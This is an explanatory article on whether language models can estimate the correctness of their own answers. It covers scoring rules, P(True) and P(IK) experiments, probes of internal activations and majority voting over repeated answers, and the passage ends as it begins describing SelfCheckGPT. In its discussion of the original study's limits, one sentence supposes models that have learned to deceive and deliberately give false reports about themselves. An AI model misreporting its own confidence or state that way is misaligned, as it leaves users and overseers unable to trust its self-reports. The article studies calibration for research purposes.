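# Whether language models can predict the correctness of their own answers

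## What it means for a model to predict its own correctness, and how that is scored

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, solve mathematical problems and write software. Some of their answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. Researchers have therefore tried to get from the model, along with each answer, a probability that the answer is right. This probability is a correctness estimate, regardless of how it is obtained.

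With a trustworthy estimate of whether each answer is correct, a reader could check only the doubtful ones. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, could stop and ask a person before acting on a guess. Weather forecasters have scored their probabilities since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier published one of the measures explained below, but developers of language models seldom publish such scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks, but nothing in any of the nine on whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

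### Four ways to get an estimate

Suppose a model answers "James Monroe" to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", which comes from a prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper on experiments at the AI company Anthropic. The right answer is Thomas Jefferson. There are four common ways to obtain a probability that the model's answer is right.

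One is to read it off the model's own arithmetic. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature, which matters mainly for repeated sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from all the text before that token. This product shrinks with every added token, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens with probability 0.9 each have a product of 0.73 and a geometric mean of 0.9.

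OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, has a model sort headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gives the token "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. The guide also includes a cautionary example in which a model judges whether an article on Ada Lovelace fully answers a question. The article answers it only in part, but the model gives "True" a probability of 99.59%. A high token probability means that the model was likely to produce that output, even if the output is wrong.

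A token probability applies to a specific string of text, and the same answer can be written in different ways. A model that divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" will look unsure of both, even though they are the same answer. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only what came before them. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

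A follow-up question avoids the problem of wording. The researcher shows the model the question and the proposed answer, "James Monroe", asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability the model assigns to (A). Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(True).

The researcher can also ask the model for its confidence, typically by prompting it for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. This is called stated confidence, and it works on any model that accepts text. However, the numbers cluster on a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

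The last way is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. The prompt by Kadavath and colleagues lists five candidate answers: Jefferson twice, and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. If a model had produced those five, its sample agreement would be 40% for Jefferson and 20% for Monroe.

Repeated answers differ only because the program draws each token at random, and temperature controls how random the draw is. At $T = 1$ the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and lower ones push them further apart. For example, two tokens at 80% and 20% move to about 67% and 33% at $T = 2$, and to about 94% and 6% at $T = 0.5$. Close to zero, the most probable token is almost always drawn, so the samples are nearly identical and even 100% agreement among them is uninformative.

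Which methods an outsider can use depends on the company that runs the model. According to an error message reproduced in a user thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Anthropic rejects any request that changes the temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that its Python library dropped the setting in August. Anyone can still use stated confidence and repeated sampling at the default temperature.

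### Before the answer and after it

A model can estimate whether an existing answer is correct, as with "James Monroe" above, or whether it will answer a question correctly before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make the advance estimate from the question alone and named it P(IK), for "I know".

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, put the difference into symbols. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the model's working, $\hat{y}$ its answer, and $c$ a label that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

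$$p_{\text{advance}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts. Before every attempt, the ideal estimate of its chance of success is 70%. After an attempt, if any mistake is visible in the working, the ideal estimate is low for the three failures and high for the seven successes. A model could be good at one kind of estimate and bad at the other.

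Reasoning models can do the whole task in their hidden reasoning before they write down an "advance" estimate, which makes it hard to separate estimates made before doing the task from those made after. To avoid this problem, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) allowed no hidden reasoning when they collected advance estimates on 1,140 programming tasks for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

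A model can also have a good chance of answering correctly without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picks whole numbers from this range at random will be right about three times in four, so an advance estimate of 75% would be accurate even if the model had no idea what a composite number is.

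### Calibration and discrimination

Every score in common use needs the estimate $p_i$ and the label $c_i$ for each answer $i$. The label is easy to get for multiple-choice questions, code with tests, or sums with a single result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that, for an essay or a long summary, researchers have yet to agree on what "correct" should mean or which probability should count as the model's confidence.

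Calibration is how closely a model's estimates of its chance of being right match how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them are. Discrimination is how well the estimates rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the estimates are.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by the size of the estimate, takes the gap in each group between the share of right answers (acc) and the average estimate (conf), and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

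$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A score of zero is perfect. Because the score uses the absolute value of the gap, it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Researchers therefore often also report overconfidence, the average estimate minus the true success rate.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, and lower is better:

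$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

It has a property that ECE lacks. Say an answer has a true chance $a$ of being right and the model gives it the estimate $q$. The expected penalty is

$$a(1-q)^2 + (1-a)q^2 = a(1-a) + (q-a)^2$$

which is smallest when $q = a$. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost points. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule, and it makes the Brier score a natural target for training: *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training for calibrated stated confidence in just these terms. The other part, $a(1-a)$, is the price of real uncertainty. Even a perfectly honest 60% costs 0.24 on average.

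AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with estimates $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher estimate, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The score depends only on the order of the estimates, so halving every estimate leaves it unchanged.

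### Two models with sixty right answers each

Two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A assigns every answer a 60% probability of being correct. Model B assigns 99% to each right answer and 85% to each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.85 ≈ 0.35 |
| Brier score | 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.01² + 0.4 × 0.85² ≈ 0.29 |
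| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | about 33 points |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and has the better ECE and Brier score, but its confidence scores can't be used to identify any of its errors. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a cut-off at 90% confidence completely separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

B's fault is also easier to fix. Anyone with a batch of marked answers can see that B gives 99% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Replacing those estimates with 100% and 0% reduces the Brier score to zero. Relabeling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A's estimates are all the same number.

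*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, even though they made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling often fixed this. The method divides a network's scores by a single well-chosen number, called the temperature. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), the temperature is usually above 1 because such networks tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling would not be enough for Model B, because in a choice between "true" and "false", a higher temperature pulls 85% towards 50% but never below it.

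Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment than calibration, because it does not show users what a given confidence score means. This criticism is fair for someone who sees a single answer with "85%" beside it, but too harsh for a company that can grade a few hundred answers and set its own cut-off.

A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the answers are grouped. A third model, also right 60 times in 100, might attach 59% to its right answers and 61% to its wrong ones. With ten groups of equal width, the boundary at 60% separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.49. With four groups, all the answers fall between 50% and 75%, the average estimate is 59.8%, and the ECE is 0.002. The effect is smaller in real data but still noticeable. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Dai and Wang got 0.082 with ten groups of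 equal width, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups holding equal numbers of answers. Part of the reason is that stated confidence clusters at a few values, so a small shift in a boundary can move many answers at once. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that groups with equal numbers of answers generally give the less biased figure.

The method of computing ECE does not always matter much. When Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities, switching methods changed the gap between the two by at most 0.027, while changing the text before the answer changed it by 0.287 on average. Still, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two published ECE figures is too small to support a conclusion.

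When a newer model is reported to be "better calibrated", it may only be making fewer mistakes. If two models give 100% confidence to every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40, although they express confidence in exactly the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found the same pattern across 40 comparisons of paired models, where a bigger lead in accuracy tended to come with a bigger apparent lead in calibration (a correlation of −0.67). The ranking often reversed when they adjusted for accuracy, for instance by keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

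### Where researchers disagree

Researchers interpret these estimates in four ways. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that large models mostly know what they know when asked in a suitable format. Others trust agreement among a model's repeated answers more than anything the model reports about itself. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) explains that a confident model should give stable answers, though a model can also repeat the same mistake. A third group focuses on training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense hold that post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, damages estimates that were reasonably good before it, while Finlay and colleagues use further training to improve them. Finally, Kadavath and colleagues questioned their own work, because a model that seems to predict its own success may only be judging how hard the question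 is for anyone.

These views can all be partly true. They lead to different expectations about whether a model can judge its own answers fairly, whether estimates that work on trivia still work on an unfamiliar subject or in a new format, and how well an agent can forecast the result of hours of work it has not yet done.

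## The case that models largely know which answers they get right

The original evidence for this view comes from experiments at Anthropic in which Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) and P(IK). They used four models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Except in one short experiment on assistants, these were base models, trained only to predict text. All four are weak by the standards of 2026, but researchers still use P(True) and P(IK).

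### Choosing among lettered options

The simplest case is a question with lettered options, because the whole answer is a single token. The prompt gives the question, lists the options as (A), (B) and (C), and ends with the word "Answer". The model's probability for each letter serves as its estimate of how likely that option is to be correct, so it doesn't matter that one answer can have several wordings.

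In this format the largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests from many research groups. Calibration improved with model size, and also when the prompt began with a few worked examples. The result also held on LogiQA, a set of logic problems that were hard for the models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues saw no link between the model's accuracy and its calibration across the tests in BIG Bench, so high accuracy does not explain the result.

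Calibration depended a good deal on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out its chosen option in full, and worse again when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

Picking a letter only requires comparing the options. To test whether a model could judge a single answer by itself, the researchers showed it each question twice, once with the right option and once with a random wrong one, and asked whether the proposed answer was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated on this task too, except when it gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, where it was overconfident.

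### P(True): judging an answer the model has just given

For P(True), the model first answers an open question at temperature 1, then gets the same true-or-false question about that answer. The prompt does not identify the answer as the model's own.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this on five kinds of task: trivia questions (TriviaQA), arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a story (LAMBADA), school mathematics problems in words (GSM8K) and writing short Python programs (HumanEval). They expected judging a model's own answers to be harder than judging options written by people. A wrong answer that the model produced is fairly plausible by its own estimate, so it is likely to be hard to tell from a correct one.

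In the basic version, which the researchers call "zero-shot", the prompt contained six fixed examples but none from the test in question. Calibration was poor. Typical values of P(True) were close to 50%, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. The ranking was much better, with the largest model giving noticeably higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

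Putting twenty marked examples from the same test into the prompt mostly repaired the calibration but improved AUROC much less. One likely reason is that the examples show roughly how often answers on that test are right, which helps a model set the general level of its estimates but not pick out the answers it should doubt.

A different change improved the judgments themselves. Before asking about one answer, the researchers showed the model five answers it had given to the same question, as in the prompt about the third president. Performance rose clearly on the short-answer tasks and less on programs and word problems. The extra samples probably helped less with programs because two correct programs can share almost no lines, while short answers are easy to compare.

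Answers with P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. Even a moderately good check can have a large effect. For example, suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the check accepts 32 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right.

### Why checking might be easier than answering

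As the models grew, the gap in accuracy between accepted answers and all answers widened. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. This is surprising because larger models also make more sophisticated mistakes, which should be harder to catch. In their tests, models of every size judged the answers of small models more accurately than those of large ones. But larger models were better judges, even of their own answers.

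The widening gap alone overstates how much checking improves with size, because the gap also depends on how often a model answers correctly. If a model that is right only 1% of the time uses the check from the example above, which accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, about 4% of the accepted answers are right. That is a gain of 3 points instead of 33, although the check is just as good. Small models got almost every program wrong, so part of the growth in the gap would have appeared even if checking had not improved. The Brier scores have a related problem, since a model that always fails can get an excellent score by putting every estimate near zero. Comparing judges by AUROC avoids both problems and still favours the larger models, so the conclusion that checking improves with size is sound. It is harder to establish whether checking improves faster than answering, because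 the two have no common scale.

In some tasks, there is good reason to expect checking an answer to be easier than finding it. Confirming that two numbers are the factors of a third takes one multiplication, while finding them can take a long search. The reason is less obvious for plain facts, since someone who doesn't know a country's capital cannot work it out. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare the advantage for facts to the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list.

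Researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. Each model trained on ten paraphrases of every fact, and the researchers repeatedly tested whether it could state the fact and whether it could confirm or reject a proposed version. All the models learned to check facts before they learned to state them. At some points, a model did far better than chance at checking a fact but almost never produced it. When training moved on to unrelated material, the ability to state the facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

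GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, showed the same pattern on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. Asked directly for a score, it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Given one correct and one incorrect score for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time and only the incorrect one about 2% of the time. Otherwise, it would accept both or neither.

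However, someone else had supplied the wrong scores in that test. When a model checks its own wrong answer, that answer is the one it was inclined to give, so the advantage is probably smaller. Davidson and colleagues also found that after a model had trained on the new version of a changed fact, it stated the new answer but still confirmed both the old and the new. A P(True) check could therefore rate an out-of-date answer highly for a reason unrelated to guessing.

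### P(IK): predicting success from the question alone

P(True) is a judgment about an answer. To find out whether a model could also learn which *questions* it can answer, Kadavath and colleagues had to train it.

They began by drawing 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and marking them. The share of right answers became the target: with 20 right out of 30, the ideal estimate is 67%. They then added a new output to the model, a "value head" that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the question and produces one number between 0 and 1. Finally, they trained the whole model together with the new output. If $s$ is the share of right answers and $p$ the estimate, the average penalty for a question is

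$$L(p) = -s\ln p - (1-s)\ln(1-p)$$

Like the Brier score, this penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the true success rate, $p = s$. In practice, the researchers fed in the same question 30 times, 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", which is equivalent.

They also tried a version without the added output, in which they asked the model how confidently it could answer a question and it replied in words, in steps of 10%. They had hoped this version would adapt well to new tasks with a few examples, but they dropped it after early trials showed no major gain.

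On trivia questions it had not seen in training, the largest model was very well calibrated and separated the questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The table compares two versions of the model on other kinds of task, one trained only on trivia and the other on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither version trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
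|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate questions that the model usually gets right (more than half of the 30 samples) from questions that it usually gets wrong. With training on trivia only, every figure is above 0.5, the score for guessing, so some of what the models learned carried over to very different tasks. It carried over better in larger models. But apart from arithmetic, the figures for new tasks are modest, and direct training on a task raised them a great deal. GSM8K is the only task in the table that neither version was trained on, and the results there suggest that variety in training helps even with unfamiliar tasks.

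The score of 0.928 on arithmetic calls for some caution. The problems ranged from 4 plus 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, and the larger ones are plainly harder, so a model could do well by noticing the size of the numbers. Kadavath and colleagues were aware of the general problem. They compared two differently trained models and found only a small sign of knowledge specific to each model in its estimates.

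Calibration carried over less well than ranking. The version trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On arithmetic it ranked questions very well, but its Brier score of 0.194 was more than four times that of the version trained on four tasks. On LAMBADA it gave low estimates to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Broader training changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident on GSM8K. Someone using such a model on a new subject could put some trust in the order of its estimates, but would need a batch of marked answers to find out how often answers with a given estimate are correct.

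### Adding an article or a hint

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

The average P(IK) for trivia questions also rose when the prompt included a relevant article, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them. If the model had learned only which topics are obscure, its estimate should have stayed the same, because adding an article doesn't make a topic less obscure. The model seems to have learned to estimate something closer to whether it can get the answer from the information available to it.

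The experiments with hints tested this more strictly. The researchers added part or all of a worked solution to GSM8K problems, and P(IK) generally rose as they revealed more of it, more steadily in the version trained on four tasks. They then gave that version bad hints, which were the model's own failed solutions to the same problem, and irrelevant hints, which were solutions to other problems. Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK), so the model was not just reacting to extra text. Bad hints produced lower estimates than good ones but still partly misled the model. This is a problem for using such estimates to catch errors, because a bad hint looks much like a model's own half-finished mistaken solution.

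### What the original study left open

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged several limits. They studied base models, and expected models with later training to be less well calibrated. They tested open-ended answers on only a handful of tasks. Base models also learn by imitating human writing, so the experiments could not separate what is true from what people generally say. A popular error could get a high P(True), and the marking would catch it only if the answer key did not contain the same error. The study also did not cover models that have learned to deceive, which might deliberately give false reports about themselves.

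It also offered no full account of why a base model should be calibrated in the first place. Nothing in the training asks for honest confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose that on some group of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer, counting all its wordings, and that this answer is right 60% of the time. If we treat everything else as a single alternative, the average penalty is

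$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Putting 60% on the favourite answer would give a penalty of about 0.673. The model could therefore do better by lowering the probability whenever it puts 70% on the favourite. Long training should already have made such a simple correction.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule of this kind would reduce its penalty. They assume that real training finds all the easy reductions, and support this with partial proofs and experiments. To lower the probability of its most likely answer, a model must also be able to estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give that answer. It doesn't need to estimate whether the answer is correct. If the theory is right, a base model that answers directly has a kind of forecast of its own behaviour, and training has tied that forecast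 to how often its answers are right.

They checked this on two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the estimate. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated. This is consistent with the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

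This strongly supports the claim that base models contain good information about their chances of answering correctly. It supports less directly the claim that they can report that information, since the estimate came from counting answers, not from asking the model. The theory also applies only to models whose training rewards accurate prediction of text, and most models people use have had further training of other kinds.

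### The same check on newer models

P(True) still ranks answers fairly well on such models. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, tried a simplified version on five open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. After each answer they asked whether it was correct, allowed only "Yes" or "No", and calculated

$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The division matters when a model gives much of its probability to words other than "Yes" and "No". If it gives 30% to "Yes" and 10% to "No", dividing 30 by their total of 40 gives an estimate of 75%. For the smallest Gemma model on trivia, the division alone raised AUROC from 0.520 to 0.775.

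Without any worked examples, AUROC on trivia and GSM8K ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across the five models. Calibration varied much more, with ECE ranging from 0.026 to 0.411. The estimates tended to be near zero or near one.

Even these crude estimates were useful. Xie and colleagues let a small Qwen model look up documents only when it estimated that its first answer had less than a 10% chance of being correct. The model looked up documents for a quarter of the trivia questions, and its accuracy rose by 9.1 percentage points, about half the 17.8-point gain from doing so for every question. Looking up documents for a random quarter would have raised accuracy by about 4.4 points.

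Much stronger models show signs of the same ability. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a test in which a leading model forecast its success on 100 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates were biased overall, but they ranked the conjectures well. The test is hard because the model made its forecasts before any answer key existed and could not have memorised which problems are solvable.

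Conversely, a model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when it is not much more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models released by June were overconfident about which portraits were real, by up to 29 percentage points. The leading July models were nearly calibrated on average, with a gap of 0.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. But even the July models were at most 12.4 points more confident when right than when wrong, and one June model accepted a fake portrait as real with 95% confidence.

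### Reading the estimate from inside the model

Much of the recent support for this view comes from studies that use probes instead of asking the model to judge its own answers. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. In these studies, the probe learns to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

P(IK) involved retraining the whole model, so sceptics could object that the training had created the ability it was meant to reveal. A probe leaves the model as it is. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest probe possible on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations $h$ at the end of each question, before the model had written anything, and averaged them separately for the questions it went on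 to get right and those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A direction found on trivia had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.60. A similar pattern appeared in 2022, when training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to word problems. The models' stated confidence did worse on trivia, at 0.50 to 0.64. Some models occasionally replied that they didn't know, and those questions lay at the lowest end of the scale. As few as 160 marked questions were enough to find a useful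 direction, which is hard to explain unless the information was already there in a simple form.

Models may still have advance information about whether they will solve mathematics problems, because the failure on GSM8K was a failure to carry over from trivia. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems and got an AUROC above 0.7 in most settings. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) reports that a probe could predict whether a model's reasoning would succeed before the model wrote the first word of it. The probe was right 60% to 76% of the time on six sets of problems and beat a classifier that saw only the text of the question.

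Correctness is harder to predict in advance when the model does more reasoning before answering. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the AUROC of a simple probe fell from 0.78 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.64 at the highest, while the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so at least some of the information remained in a form less accessible to the simple probe. This fits the condition in the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, since a model can predict less about its answer at the start when reaching that answer takes more work.

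Prediction becomes easier once the model has begun its answer. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports about 75% accuracy for predictions from the activations at the answer's first token. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a larger predictor with about 5 million parameters. It uses activations from the whole answer and the model's attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. On competition mathematics, its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen models and 0.85 for GPT-OSS-20B. For the smallest Qwen model, a probe that used only the final token reached 0.86, compared with 0.95 for Gnosis. Gnosis was almost as accurate after 40% of a solution as at the end, so a program could use it to stop a failing attempt early.

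Gnosis also worked on a model related to the one it was trained on. A version trained on the smallest Qwen model reached 0.93 on a larger Qwen model's solutions, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. Much of what Gnosis detects must therefore be common to failing solutions in general, or at least to those from one family of models. This makes it a good error detector but weaker evidence for self-knowledge in any strict sense.

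*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) provides the strongest hint that models have more specific information about their answers. A model's activations just after an answer predicted which of its errors it would be able to correct, but its token probabilities and stated confidence did not. This prediction requires information about whether the model has a better answer available, not just whether the current answer looks wrong.

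### Whether the model uses what a probe can find

A probe is a separate program, so its success doesn't prove that the model itself uses the information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asks how much of this supposedly hidden knowledge can be detected only with access to the inside of a model. The simple "Yes" and "No" probabilities used by Xie and colleagues suggest that a fair amount of it can be detected without that access.

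*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when Gemma 3 27B had the option to abstain, its internal confidence drove the choice. This supports the view that models act on a sense of what they know. However, the activations representing this confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so in this test the model's confidence was a weak guide to whether its answers were correct.

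Training can improve such estimates, as P(IK) showed, but it may not help with the errors that matter most. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. They found that the trained confidence reflected two distinct signals, and concluded that this kind of training may not teach models to detect their confident errors. Users most need estimates for these errors, because they can often spot a hesitant wrong answer themselves.

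## The case for comparing repeated answers instead of asking the model

A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten seems more confident than one that gives ten different answers, whatever confidence each reports. Some researchers therefore estimate correctness from how consistent a model's answers are when it is asked the same question repeatedly. This requires no marked answers, extra training or access to the model's internals, but it relies on the assumption that wrong answers vary more than right ones.

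### Voting on the final answer

The best-known version, self-consistency, began as a way to get more answers right. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples so that they would write out their reasoning before each answer. The usual practice was to generate a single solution by taking the most probable token at every step. The researchers instead sampled 40 solutions and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning.

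The reason for comparing repeated answers is that there are often several valid ways to reach a problem's one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. For example, Google's PaLM model was asked for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. When it took the most probable token each time, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different calculations.

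On the GSM8K word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution gave 74.1%. The model's probabilities, adjusted for length, were nearly the same for all its solutions. Sample agreement on the chosen answer was more informative, since answers with more agreement were right more often. Wang and colleagues proposed using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Kadavath and colleagues later showed samples to the model before asking it for P(True).

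### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of five attempts is right when at least three of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

At $p = 0.6$ this comes to 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%, but at $p = 0.4$ it is only 32%. Voting therefore strengthens whichever tendency the model already has, and with 25 attempts the figures move further apart, to 85% and 15%.

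*Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of attempts in a majority vote grows without limit, the share of cases in which the majority is wrong approaches the share in which a single attempt is right less than half the time. Adding attempts can therefore lower a model's overall score. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of 40 others. On average, it gets 70 right with one attempt per question, 72 with a vote of five, 66 with a vote of 25, and 60 with unlimited attempts. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites earlier research in which accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of attempts, again because the test mixed easy and hard questions.

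When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it appears in 40% of samples and six wrong answers appear in 10% each, a vote over many samples will almost always choose it. But on hard questions, the model's most common answer is often wrong, and voting then tends to choose that wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared a vote of 64 samples with a single attempt and found that, for small models, voting reduced the chance of a right answer on most of the difficult science problems tested.

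### Checking a long answer sentence by sentence

A program can easily count votes for numbers or lettered options, but a biography has no single final answer to count. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, therefore checked one sentence at a time. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and marked only 27% as fully accurate.

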